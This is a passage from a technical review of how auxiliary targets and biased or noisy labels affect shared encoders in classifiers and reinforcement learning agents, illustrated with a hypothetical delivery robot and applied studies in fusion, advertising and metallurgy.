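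The robot's case shows when this effect becomes severe. Suppose tape and danger agree with probability $m$, and a second feature, the shape of the floor, reveals danger perfectly. If both features are coded as ±1, the average gradient on the floor feature's weight has size 0.5 at the start, when every prediction is 50%. Once the network uses the tape as well as it can, it gives the correct answer a probability of $m$ where tape and danger agree and $1-m$ where they don't, so the average gradient has size $m(1-m) + (1-m)m = 2m(1-m)$.

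| Tape and danger agree | Average gradient on the floor feature | Share of the initial gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

At 90% agreement, the network still has a clear incentive to learn the shape of the floor. At 99%, it has almost none.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. The true label depended on whether two inputs matched, which neither input reveals alone, and a third input was a shortcut that usually agreed with the label. They proved that the network learned the shortcut first and that the shortcut's growth held back learning of the true pattern. When the share of counterexamples, where the shortcut disagrees with the label, shrank towards zero as the number of inputs grew, accuracy approached 100% on ordinary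 examples and 0% on counterexamples. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been enough, up to a small factor, to learn the true pattern. With a constant share of counterexamples, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true pattern but also keeps the shortcut.

Each of these networks was trained on a single task with no auxiliary head, so the results concern which features a network learns from the main loss when several are available. Adding an auxiliary head for tape could plausibly make the problem worse by training the tape feature directly, before the main head has learned much about floors, but these experiments did not test this.

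In one comparison, Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard feature. Its internal representations closely resembled those of a network that relied on the easy feature alone. In a larger study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks with separate outputs for several features, an arrangement similar to a main head and an auxiliary head. In one experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and its share grew while the network was learning the hard feature.

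Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), suggests one reason: a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways, whereas all the natural encodings of a linear feature are equivalent.

These two-output results are less worrying than the single-output ones. Lampinen and colleagues made the features statistically independent, so neither output could use the other's feature as a shortcut, and accuracy did not fall. An auxiliary target can therefore dominate the encoder's features without harming the main task. None of these studies tests the situation that the tape label creates, where a model has an auxiliary head and both an easy and a hard feature predict the main label.

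### Extra targets that reduce spurious reliance

*Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that auxiliary targets only correlated with the main task do not always harm it. The paper judges networks by worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious attribute that the network handles worst. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so a network that relies on the background does badly on birds shown against the other background.

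Their auxiliary task was to reconstruct the input from a noisy copy. They first tried this with two artificial features, a causal one with variance 0.6 around its class average and a spurious one with variance 0.1. A network trained only on the main task tends to rely more on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. Reconstruction gives more weight to the causal feature because leaving out a feature that varies more adds more error. With the noise they added, their formula for the best reconstruction gives a weight of 0.62 to the causal feature and 0.52 to the spurious one.

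This preference helped only when Kulkarni and colleagues tightly limited the total size of the weights in the shared layer:

| Limit on the shared layer | Worst-group accuracy, main task alone | Worst-group accuracy with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 64.2% | 94.0% |
| Loose | 48.3% | 0.0% |

Under the loose limit, the layer could support both tasks while keeping the spurious feature, and the main head relied on that feature. The same auxiliary target therefore produced a large gain in one setting and complete failure on the worst group in the other.

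This is consistent with the theory of the one-feature encoder. Extra room removed all the harm there because the tape and the drop were independent, so a main head with access to both gained nothing by using the tape. When they correlate, extra room lets the main head use both. A tight limit isn't a general remedy either, because it favours whichever feature serves both losses best, and with a tape label that could be the tape.

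The gains on real data were smaller. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning a pretrained image network gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.1%, and adding a masked-image target, in which the network fills in hidden parts of the picture, did not change it. Combining the target with a penalty on the size of the shared features raised it to 83.3%, but the penalty alone gave 82.0%, and these figures varied by 3 to 5 points between runs. On a small set of online comments, a masked-word target raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3%, but adding the penalty lowered it to 53.7%. The results were more consistent when the experimenters chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. The target and penalty together then improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 2 to 7 points on the three full datasets.

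Counterexamples in the training data also matter. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, added auxiliary tasks to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences mean the same thing. With suitable tasks, the models did significantly better on examples that break the usual correlation, and no worse on ordinary ones, mostly because they generalised better from the few counterexamples in the training data. By the same reasoning, an auxiliary target may help the robot learn from a handful of unmarked stairwells, but would help little if every stairwell in the log has tape.

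How a network uses the extra information can also determine whether it helps. *In-N-Out* (2020) found that extra information could hurt performance on unfamiliar real-world data when the network received it as an input, whereas pretraining the network to predict the same information helped. This agrees with the early navigation result, in which predicting depth worked better than receiving it. It also suggests that a target that is only correlated with the main task may be safer to predict than to rely on at test time.

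Designers can even add a branch that uses a shortcut deliberately. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models that score other AI systems' answers to questions about images. During training, an auxiliary branch that receives only the text represents shortcuts that ignore the image, and the designers remove it afterwards. The remaining model relied less on text alone and was consistently more robust on unfamiliar data than a standard one. A tape branch could serve the same purpose for the robot, but only if the designer already knew that tape was a shortcut and trained the main network to do well where the tape branch fails.

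The reconstruction results depended on pretraining. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 4.5% with the main task alone and 1.7% with the auxiliary target and the penalty. They suggest that the network never learned to reconstruct images well enough for the auxiliary target to reduce its reliance on the background. Some reinforcement learning agents, such as UNREAL, also learn their encoders from scratch.

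## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, unlike a classifier, whose data stays the same whatever it predicts. A change in the agent's features can change its policy, which changes what the agent sees and which labels it collects. Five teams published experiments relevant to parts of this loop between 2022 and 2025. None varied the accuracy of a single safety label while keeping the rest of the agent fixed, and none trained a language-model agent, so their evidence about a faulty hazard head is indirect. The largest losses came when a policy had only the faulty predictions to act on.

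### Distractions in five small games

Voelcker and colleagues tested their theory of reconstruction and self-prediction on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 random seeds for each setting. Their agent was DQN, which learns a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest value. On the unaltered games, agents with either auxiliary loss did at least as well as plain DQN, and often better.

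They then added irrelevant content to the agent's observations. One version added random pixels, newly drawn for each state, and the other added two extra copies of the game Freeway, played with random button presses. The auxiliary targets were still correct, but much of what the network had to predict now had no effect on the score.

Random pixels did limited damage, and self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. Adding copies of Freeway stopped the agents from learning at all in several cases. This difference fits the theory, because random pixels have no pattern from one step to the next, while moving cars are predictable and can displace features that the value function needs, as the lamp does in the four-state example.

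However, the failures are not evidence of negative transfer. Plain DQN had the same distractions in its observations, and Voelcker and colleagues found no clear advantage for any of the three agents with the copies of Freeway.

Other results departed from the theory, which had suggested that self-prediction would handle structured distractions better than reconstruction, and that a fixed linear scrambling of the observations would leave self-prediction's solutions intact. When Voelcker and colleagues multiplied each observation by a random matrix of zeros and ones, every agent did much worse. They attribute this partly to the network's convolutional layers, which detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. Plain DQN seemed to have declined most. On Seaquest and Freeway, self-prediction recovered more of the original score than reconstruction or plain DQN.

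In Seaquest, which has the rarest rewards of the five games, an encoder trained by reconstruction alone did much better than one trained by reconstruction and the value loss together. Adding the value loss seems to have made the features worse, so when joint training gets a poor score, the auxiliary head may not be the cause.

### When accurate targets give poor features

In joint training, the value loss can correct some of the damage that an auxiliary target does. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) tested transfer without this correction. They trained a DQN agent to reach one goal in a small maze, froze its encoder, and then trained a new value network on the frozen features for each of 173 goal positions, including the original one. The comparison agent learned each goal from scratch and could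 adapt its whole network.

Each agent had at most one auxiliary target. The main comparison covered 105 sets of features, from 21 agent designs with five runs each. The designs also differed in their activation function, which transforms the encoder's final outputs. The standard choice, ReLU, sets negative outputs to zero and gave 32 features. The alternative, fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), splits the range of each output into 20 bins and activates only the bins near the output's value. This gave 640 features, most of them zero for any one observation, without adding learned parameters to the encoder.

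| Auxiliary target | Features with ReLU | Features with FTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Worse than learning from scratch overall | Better than learning from scratch |
| Reconstructing the input | Generally not useful | Generally not useful |
| Predicting the next reward | Generally not useful | Generally not useful |
| Predicting the sum of future features | Among the worst | Among the best |
| Learning values for five other goals | Best overall | Worse than with no auxiliary target |

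With ReLU, many auxiliary targets did not produce features that beat learning from scratch. The features often worked very well for goals similar to the original one, but did significantly worse than learning from scratch for dissimilar goals. With FTA, almost all the features beat learning from scratch, and their performance hardly depended on how similar the goals were. Changing the activation function had a larger effect than any auxiliary target.

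Every target in these experiments was accurate. Reward prediction may have been unhelpful because the maze's only reward was at the training goal, so the target contained no information about the other goals. A hazard label tied to one building's floor plan could have the same weakness.

Transfer gain is measured against features trained without an auxiliary target, not against learning from scratch. By this measure, learning values for five other goals helped with ReLU and hurt with FTA. Wang and colleagues found a possible reason in the features. Relative to random pairs of states, the auxiliary target made the features of consecutive states more similar with ReLU and less similar with FTA. The researchers could not explain why the same target had opposite effects.

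Wang and colleagues also tested a larger ReLU encoder with 640 features. It too transferred well to similar goals and worse to dissimilar ones, so a shortage of features does not fully explain ReLU's weaker transfer to dissimilar goals. With a linear value function, none of the features they tried beat learning from scratch. Most of the theory of auxiliary losses assumes a linear value head, so its rankings of features may not apply to networks with several layers above the encoder.

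### Predictions about different policies

A prediction about the future usually depends on how the agent will act. For example, "contact within the next few steps" could mean contact if the robot follows its current policy, drives straight on, or moves at random, and these are different targets even for the same camera image.

Rafiee and colleagues (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, compared such targets using general value functions. A general value function predicts the discounted sum of any chosen signal under a specified policy. An ordinary value function is the special case in which the signal is reward. They used two kinds of signal, the observation itself and its change from one step to the next, and four kinds of policy:

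- a policy that chose actions uniformly at random
- a "sticky" policy that often repeated its previous action
- greedy policies, each of which tried to maximise one of the signals
- the policy for the main task

An encoder was trained on the auxiliary predictions and frozen, and then a network was trained on its features to solve the main task. The four main tasks were two classic control problems (driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a two-link arm) and two small grid worlds.

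Most of the policies, including the random one, gave features that beat a baseline without pretraining. When the signal was the change in the observation, the greedy policies gave the largest improvement across the tasks. Predictions about the main-task policy were often less useful, and for the two-link arm they lowered performance below the baseline. But they worked well in the grid worlds, where the sticky policy did worse than the others.

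Rafiee and colleagues did not determine the reasons. A competent policy may visit only a narrow range of states, so the encoder learns little about the rest. Their experiments can't separate this from the effect of what is predicted, because the policy being predicted also collected the pretraining data, with the greedy policies taking turns. Training on one fixed dataset and changing only the policy that the predictions describe could separate the two.

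A target that depends on the agent's changing policy is not always harmful. Wang and colleagues used future features under the agent's current policy as a target, which produced some of the best features with FTA and some of the worst with ReLU.

### A hazard label that changes as the robot learns

If the designer computes the delivery robot's hazard label from what the robot does next, positive labels become rarer in front of hazards that the robot learns to avoid. The invented figures below illustrate how this could bias the label by giving the share of encounters labeled positive.

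| Scene (invented figures) | Early policy | Later policy | If the robot always drove straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open stairwell | 60% | 1% | 95% |
| Moving forklift | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Empty corridor | 1% | 1% | 1% |

By the later stage, the robot has learned to avoid stairwells but still struggles with forklifts. The average label for a stairwell is now the same as for an empty corridor, so the auxiliary loss no longer trains the encoder to distinguish them. If the encoder has too little capacity, it may represent both the same way. The policy still has to tell them apart, because the robot must turn away from a stairwell but continue down a corridor.

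Each label correctly records what happened on that run, so checking the labels against the log would turn up no mistakes. But the labels are a biased measure of how dangerous the scene is, and their errors depend on which hazards the robot has learned to avoid.

This could cause a cycle in which the encoder loses the stairwell feature, the robot starts falling again, and the positive labels return. None of the five teams tested for this. The policy loss might prevent the cycle by preserving the feature.

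DQN and similar algorithms train on a buffer of past steps, which may contain labels from many earlier policies. If half the stairwell examples came from the early policy and half from the later one, their average label would be about 30%, which is not the rate under either policy. The average would keep falling as new examples replaced old ones, even if the policy stopped changing.

A designer could instead define the label by a fixed behaviour, such as driving straight on for two seconds, so that its meaning stays the same throughout training. But a robot that has learned to avoid stairwells rarely drives straight at them, so it would collect few new examples for estimating the label. A simulator could supply them by testing what would happen if the robot drove straight on from each recorded position.

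Another option is to label the scene itself, for instance by using a building map to mark every position within two metres of a drop. This label does not depend on what the robot does next, but the robot's behaviour still affects how often the label is positive. If a fault flips 10% of the labels at random, then half of the positive labels are correct when 10% of frames show a hazard. Once the robot learns to keep its distance and only 1% of frames show a hazard, about 8% of the positive labels are correct, as in the earlier flipping example, even though the error rate is still 10%.

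### Policies that act on labels from GPT-4o

Correct labels can also become less useful when the policy reaches states that nobody has labelled. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) showed this in *LICORICE* with agents that have a concept bottleneck, meaning that the policy chooses each action only from predicted concepts, such as the position of an obstacle. LICORICE trains such agents with few concept labels by alternating between labelling images from the current policy, training the concept predictor on them, and improving the policy while the predictor stays fixed.

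In one test, Ye and colleagues collected all the labels in a single round, before the policy had learned anything. The labels were correct, but in PixelCartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward fell from 100% to 53% of the best achievable and the concept error rose from 0.02 to 0.08. In the three other environments they tested this way, the reward stayed at 98% or higher. Correct labels collected under an early policy can therefore be inadequate for a later one, though how much this matters depends on how far the later policy strays from the states the early one visited.

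Ye and colleagues also replaced the true labels with labels from GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images. They measured reward against a ceiling, the score of a PPO agent trained with the true concepts. PPO is a widely used algorithm that trains a policy together with a value function. The five environments were PixelCartPole, two Atari games and two small grid worlds, DoorKey and DynamicObstacles. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key and open a door, and in DynamicObstacles it must reach a goal without hitting moving balls.

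| Environment | Reward ceiling | Error in GPT-4o's labels | Concept error, GPT-4o labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels | Concept error, true labels | Reward, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.02 | 100% |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 30% | 31% | 83% | 5% | 99% |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.91 | 13% | 13% | 88% | 0% | 99% |
| Boxing | 86.05 | 82% | 98% | 22% | 5% | 100% |
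| Pong | 21 | 87% | 71% | 13% | 24% | 100% |

Rewards are given as percentages of the ceiling. For Pong, the percentage is measured from −21, the score of a random policy, so 13% is a score of about −15.5. Errors are the proportion of wrong answers, except in PixelCartPole, where they are mean squared errors.

The PixelCartPole errors are large relative to the quantities the agent has to measure. GPT-4o's mean squared error for the pole's angle was only 0.01, but this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, and the angle stays between −0.21 and 0.21. GPT-4o did even worse on speeds, which it had to infer from several frames.

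Agents with similar concept error rates can earn very different rewards. When Ye and colleagues trained a Pong agent on 1,000 true labels, it got 65% of the concepts wrong but earned 99% of the available reward. An agent trained on 5,000 GPT-4o labels got 71% wrong and earned 13%. This is probably because the Pong measure counts any inexact answer as wrong. An agent trained on true labels may usually miss the ball's position by a pixel or two, which hardly affects play, while GPT-4o's mistakes may be much larger.

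More labels did not reliably help either, as expected from the theory of biased targets. In Boxing, the reward fell from 34% to 22% as the number of GPT-4o labels rose from 1,000 to 3,000.

DynamicObstacles is the closest of these environments to the delivery robot. Its concepts include the positions of two moving obstacles and whether each neighbouring cell is free to enter. GPT-4o got 7% to 19% of the free-cell labels wrong, depending on the direction. With 100 labels, the agent's average reward was 27% of the ceiling with GPT-4o's labels and 96% with true labels, although the GPT-4o runs varied widely. With 200 GPT-4o labels, the agent reached 93%. Since all 11 concepts had errors at once, we can't tell how much of the lost reward was due to errors in the hazard labels.

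These results probably overstate the damage that a faulty auxiliary head would do. As in the bird-recognition experiments with separately trained concept predictors, the reward could not correct the concept predictor, and the policy had no other source of information about the image. Ye and colleagues did not report how GPT-4o's labels would affect an ordinary agent with a side head, or compare their agents with one trained on images without concepts, so the losses do not measure transfer gain. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

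### Separate encoders for the policy and the value function

Whether a faulty target can damage the policy also depends on which encoder it trains. The delivery robot's policy and value function share an encoder. If they had separate encoders, an auxiliary head attached to the value function's encoder would send no gradient into the policy's encoder.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two designs on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with many different levels. (The actor is the policy network and the critic is the value network.) They estimated how much information each encoder's features contained about several quantities. With PPO, separating the encoders had these effects compared with sharing one:

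| Information in the features about | Policy's encoder | Value function's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

When the policy and value function had separate encoders, the policy's encoder specialised in information about actions, and the value function's encoder in how situations develop over time. Separate encoders also gave better scores, and not just because they had more parameters, since a PPO agent with separate encoders outperformed one with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters.

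Garcin and colleagues used a simple example to show why the best features for the policy and the value function can conflict. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and has to accept the good ones and reject the defective ones. If it always decides correctly, the expected reward depends on how many parts are left, not on whether the current one is defective. The smallest encoder that predicts value perfectly would therefore discard the information the policy needs most.

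The same conflict arises with the stairwell. Once the robot reliably turns away, a stairwell may have nearly the same value as an empty corridor, and the outcome-based hazard label is nearly the same for both. In a shared encoder, only the policy loss would then preserve the distinction between them. With separate encoders, a designer could attach the hazard head to the value function's encoder so that its gradients don't affect the policy's features.

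Even then, errors in the value function can still reach the policy through the advantage, which estimates how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. PPO increases the probability of actions with a positive advantage and reduces that of actions with a negative one. It usually calculates the advantage from the value estimates $V$ along the recorded path:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\kappa)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

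Here $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\kappa$, often 0.95, sets how much weight later steps receive.

Suppose the robot is in a corridor with a value of 5 and accelerates towards a dark stairwell, after which it can no longer stop. The fall costs 10, so with no discounting, the true advantage of accelerating is −15. But the value function does not distinguish the stairwell from a corridor, so it keeps estimating 5 until the fall. Every $\delta$ before the fall is zero, and the $\delta$ at the fall is −15. If the fall happens one step after the robot accelerates, the estimated advantage is −14.25, which is close to correct. If it happens 20 steps later, the estimate is only −5.4. The update still discourages accelerating, but the estimated advantage is only about a third of the true one.

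Garcin and colleagues found evidence that the value function influences the policy's features even when the encoders are separate. One of their auxiliary objectives, MICo, arranges features according to differences in value. When they applied it only to the value function's encoder, the policy's features often changed in a similar way, though less strongly. They considered whether the value function might have caused the policy's encoder to extract more information about value, or led the agent to collect observations that contained more of it.

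To distinguish the two explanations, they measured the share of the available value information that the policy's encoder retained. With PPO, MICo did not significantly change this share, which supports the second explanation, that the value function influenced where the agent went and therefore what data its policy encoder learned from. This bias in data collection generally lowered performance. Similarly, a faulty hazard head on the value function's encoder could lead the robot to explore the wrong parts of the building, even though the head sends no gradient into the policy's encoder.

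Some algorithms also deliberately restore a direct path. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which Garcin and colleagues also tested, periodically trains the policy's encoder to predict value through an extra head. This can help, and they found that large, varied batches of data were important for the benefit. However, the head's targets come partly from the value function's own estimates, so if a biased hazard label has distorted those estimates, the policy's encoder is trained on biased auxiliary labels. PPG penalizes changes to the policy's action probabilities during this training, but the penalty doesn't correct the labels.

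Keeping auxiliary heads away from the policy's encoder also gives up their possible benefits. When Garcin and colleagues applied auxiliary objectives to that encoder, predicting the environment's dynamics tended to improve PPG and a close variant of it, but not PPO. MICo generally made performance worse, and predicting the advantage made no noticeable difference on its own. But PPO's performance rose sharply when they combined advantage prediction on the policy's encoder with MICo on the value function's encoder. Testing each head separately could therefore lead a designer to reject two targets that work well together.

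## Evidence from applied systems trained on real auxiliary labels

Researchers in three recent studies, in fusion research, advertising and metallurgy, trained networks on several labels that came from ordinary practice. In each study, at least one task did worse with some of the extra labels than without them. None of the researchers measured how many of their labels were wrong, so label error is only one possible cause. The tasks may also have had too little in common, one may have had far more data than another, or the training procedure may have balanced them badly.

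### Disruption alarms in a fusion device

A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma in place. Sometimes the plasma suddenly collapses, which is called a disruption and can damage the machine. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST*, trained networks on recordings from EAST, a Chinese tokamak, to do four yes-or-no tasks:

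- disruption prediction (DP), which should raise an alarm at least 10 milliseconds before the collapse
- detecting edge-localized modes (ELMs), which are bursts of heat and particles from the plasma's edge
- detecting a MARFE, a pattern of radiation from the edge that can mean the plasma is close to its density limit
- identifying whether the plasma is in high- or low-confinement mode (H/L)

An expert on each phenomenon provided the labels. For DP, the expert labeled each discharge (one run of the machine) as a whole, and a fixed rule turned that label into labels for short windows of time. The rule labeled the last 200 milliseconds before a disruption as dangerous, and training left out everything earlier in that discharge. But warning signs begin at different times in different discharges. If they begin 80 milliseconds before the disruption, the rule labels 120 milliseconds of ordinary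 plasma as dangerous.

The joint network used shared feature extractors and a separate branch for each task. Jia and colleagues searched up to 400 combinations of settings, including the loss weights, and ranked the resulting models on validation data. They then retrained the top-ranked settings with 15 random seeds. The table shows the average test AUC, which is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

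| Task | Training discharges | Separate networks | Conventional joint training | Teacher-guided joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP | 1,871 | 0.9674 | 0.9647 | 0.9732 |
| ELM | 150 | 0.9926 | 0.9913 | 0.9934 |
| MARFE | 79 | 0.9909 | 0.9881 | 0.9942 |
| H/L | 92 | 0.9918 | 0.9983 | 0.9978 |

In the original search, all ten leading conventional models scored below the single-task baseline on DP and above it on H/L. The baseline's DP score of 0.9708 came from a lucky run, though, since none of its 15 retrained copies reached that score. All ten models also scored below the copies' average of 0.9674, so the negative transfer on DP looks real, but for the top-ranked settings it is less than half as large as in the original comparison.

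After joint training, Jia and colleagues froze the shared extractors and trained each branch further on its own task, so a poorly trained DP branch is unlikely to explain the drop in DP performance. The drop probably comes from the shared features or from settings chosen to suit all four tasks. The search rewarded good results on every task, so it is unclear whether a search for disruption prediction alone could have found weights that avoided the drop.

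For each task, Jia and colleagues combined the ten best single-task networks into a "teacher". They then trained the joint network to match the experts' labels and, through a technique called distillation, the teachers' probabilities. They switched distillation off for any window where the joint network was already closer to the expert's label than the teacher was. The teachers also supplied targets for windows that no expert had labelled for a given task. In the DP loss, they gave extra weight to the window in each discharge to which the DP teacher assigned the highest probability of disruption.

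All ten leading teacher-guided models beat the single-task baselines on all four tasks. To see which part of the method mattered, Jia and colleagues retrained the best model with distillation, the extra window weight, or both removed. DP scored 0.9587 with neither, 0.9707 with distillation alone, 0.9708 with the extra window weight alone and 0.9732 with both.

The extra weight did not change the three auxiliary labels, yet it helped DP as much as distillation did. This suggests that part of the problem was how the network learned from the DP labels themselves. The 200-millisecond rule can't fully explain the problem, because the single-task network learned from the same labels.

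Jia and colleagues did not test a single-task DP network with the same guidance as a control. The guidance might have improved that network just as much, so it may have compensated for negative transfer without removing its cause.

Disruption prediction also suffered in a second EAST study. *FusionMMT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined it with classifying ELMs and estimating how well the plasma holds its energy. The study used camera images as well as sensor signals, and trained in three stages to reduce conflict between the tasks. According to Jia and colleagues, its disruption score was still lower than that of a single-task network. This makes a flaw specific to one team's labels or network a less likely explanation, although both teams studied the same machine.

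The EAST results leave all four explanations open. DP had 12 to 24 times as many training discharges as the other tasks, and nobody reported how often a second expert would have agreed with the labels. Disagreement between experts could matter a great deal. *Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (2025), a study of a different tokamak, describes inconsistent labelling as one of the biggest obstacles to good performance. For that reason, a single expert labelled all 302 discharges in that study, though the paper acknowledges that this expert's biases would remain.

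Experts could mark when the warning signs began in a sample of disruptive EAST discharges. If retraining both the single-task and joint networks on those times closed the gap between them, the 200-millisecond rule would be a likely cause. A second expert could relabel a sample for the other three tasks. Training on equal numbers of discharges would test the effect of unequal data.

### One purchase, four labels

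People often click several ads for a product before buying it, and advertisers use different rules to decide which click gets the credit. In *MAC*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) released 79 million ad clicks from the shopping site Taobao, each labelled under four such rules.

| Rule | Clicks that receive credit | Share of all clicks labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Last-click | Friday | 1.6% |
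| First-click | Monday | 1.8% |
| Linear | All three, equally | 5.3% |
| Data-driven | Those that a causal model estimates contributed | 4.3% |

The main task was to predict whether a click would receive any credit under one chosen attribution rule, and the auxiliary tasks were to predict the same thing under the other rules. A first-click label is correct by definition, but it measures something different from a last-click label, so it is a misaligned target.

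With last-click as the main rule, every joint network beat the single-task baseline. The scores below are AUCs for ranking each user's own clicks, averaged over users and multiplied by 100. The last two columns show the effect of adding PCGrad, the gradient correction described earlier, or GCS, which sets auxiliary weights by how closely the gradients align.

| Network | What the tasks share | Score | With PCGrad | With GCS |
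|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | Nothing | 74.24 | | |
| Shared-Bottom | One set of lower layers | 75.71 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| MMoE | Several subnetworks ("experts"), mixed differently for each task | 75.71 | +0.02 | +0.19 |
| PLE | Some experts, while others belong to one task | 75.83 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| HoME | Experts with additional gates | 75.94 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| NATAL | Lower layers, with auxiliary features passed to the main head | 76.13 | +0.05 | −0.42 |
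| MoAE | Experts as in PLE, with features passed on as in NATAL | 76.36 | −0.11 | −0.32 |

When Wu and colleagues set the auxiliary weights to zero, every network scored within 0.13 points of the baseline, so the gains did not come from the joint networks' extra parameters.

Both corrections helped the two simplest networks. GCS lowered the scores of all four stronger networks, while PCGrad lowered two and raised two. Repeated runs of NATAL varied by about 0.08 points, so the smallest changes mean little. Wu and colleagues concluded that a well-designed architecture is more effective than either correction. A plausible reason, which they did not test, is that the stronger networks already keep conflicting updates apart, so a correction mainly discards useful information from the auxiliary labels.

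They also tried the corrections only with last-click as the main rule, where the auxiliary labels were already helping. The harm appeared when first-click was the main rule:

| Auxiliary labels added to MoAE | Change in first-click score |
|---|---|
| Last-click | +0.32 |
| Data-driven | −0.39 |
| Linear | −0.85 |
| All three | −0.73 |

Wu and colleagues describe first-click labels as noisy because much can happen between the first click and the purchase. As evidence, they report that the causal model gave first-click positives slightly less credit than an equal split would, and last-click positives slightly more. This shows that the two ways of assigning credit differ, but not that either is wrong. Although first-click labels are hard to predict, they were useful as an auxiliary target, raising MoAE's last-click score by 1.43 points, almost twice as much as the data-driven labels did.

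Every click has all four labels, so unequal amounts of data can't explain the harm, although the rules produce different numbers of positives. The study can't distinguish harm caused by noise in the first-click labels from harm caused by a poor match between the rules. The auxiliary weight may also have been too large, because the search didn't include values below 0.1.

Testing smaller weights would be easy. To test noise, the researchers could add random errors to the last-click labels until they were as hard to predict as the first-click labels. If the linear labels then began to harm last-click prediction, noise alone would be enough to cause the problem. Checking whether a rule credits the right clicks would require a different measurement, such as withholding ads from randomly chosen shoppers and comparing their purchases with those of shoppers who were shown ads.

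### Alloys with 65 times as much data for one property

Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained networks to predict three properties from an alloy's composition. The dataset had 52,388 labels for electrical resistivity but only 800 for hardness and 840 for whether the alloy forms an amorphous (non-crystalline) solid. Most alloys had only one of the three labels. Two of the networks were trained jointly on the three tasks with a shared encoder, and one of these also learned how strongly each task should influence the others. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a network explains, and recall is the share of amorphous alloys it finds.

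| Measure | Separate networks | Joint network | Joint network with learned links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistivity, $R^2$ | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| Hardness, $R^2$ | 0.832 | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Amorphous alloys, recall | 61.7% | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| Amorphous alloys, AUC | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.912 |

Hardness prediction worsened most. The gain in recall amounts to about five more alloys found out of 46 in the test set. AUC fell slightly, so the joint networks may have labelled more alloys amorphous without getting better at distinguishing amorphous alloys from the others.

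Kang then changed the amount of resistivity data while keeping all the hardness data:

| Resistivity samples | Hardness, $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

This is the most direct causal evidence in the three studies, because only one variable changed. The rise and fall also fits the trade-off between bias and variance described earlier. But the gain at 5,000 samples depends on the baseline. In another of Kang's experiments, a network trained on hardness alone reached 0.868, well above the 0.832 in the main comparison, and adding resistivity data never improved on that higher score.

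Kang argues that the two properties also need different features. To test this, Kang froze an encoder trained only on resistivity and trained a new head to predict hardness from its features. The new head scored 0.860, and Kang concluded that resistivity features don't help predict hardness. Yet 0.860 is almost as good as learning from scratch and far better than joint training, so the frozen features must have kept most of the information needed to predict hardness. This suggests an optimisation problem more than incompatible tasks. A frozen encoder with random weights would be a useful control, since with only 21 inputs it might do nearly as well.

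The loss weights were part of the problem. Kang had multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to compensate for the shortage of data, and this made training unstable. Kang reduced the weight to 10 for the tests of possible remedies, and the joint network then scored 0.761 on hardness.

| Remedy | Resistivity, $R^2$ | Hardness, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.761 |
| PCGrad | 0.852 | 0.855 |
| GradNorm (adjusts task weights during training) | 0.873 | 0.786 |
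| GradNorm and extra weight on rare values | 0.894 | 0.789 |

PCGrad worked best for predicting hardness but made resistivity predictions worse. Combining GradNorm with extra weight on rare values improved both, and nearly restored resistivity to its single-task score. No remedy brought both properties back to the level of separate networks. In a further test, giving each task its own encoder and penalising differences between the encoders raised the hardness score from 0.735 to 0.764. Some results need checking because two different loss functions produced identical scores to three decimal places on all three tasks, which may indicate a coding error.

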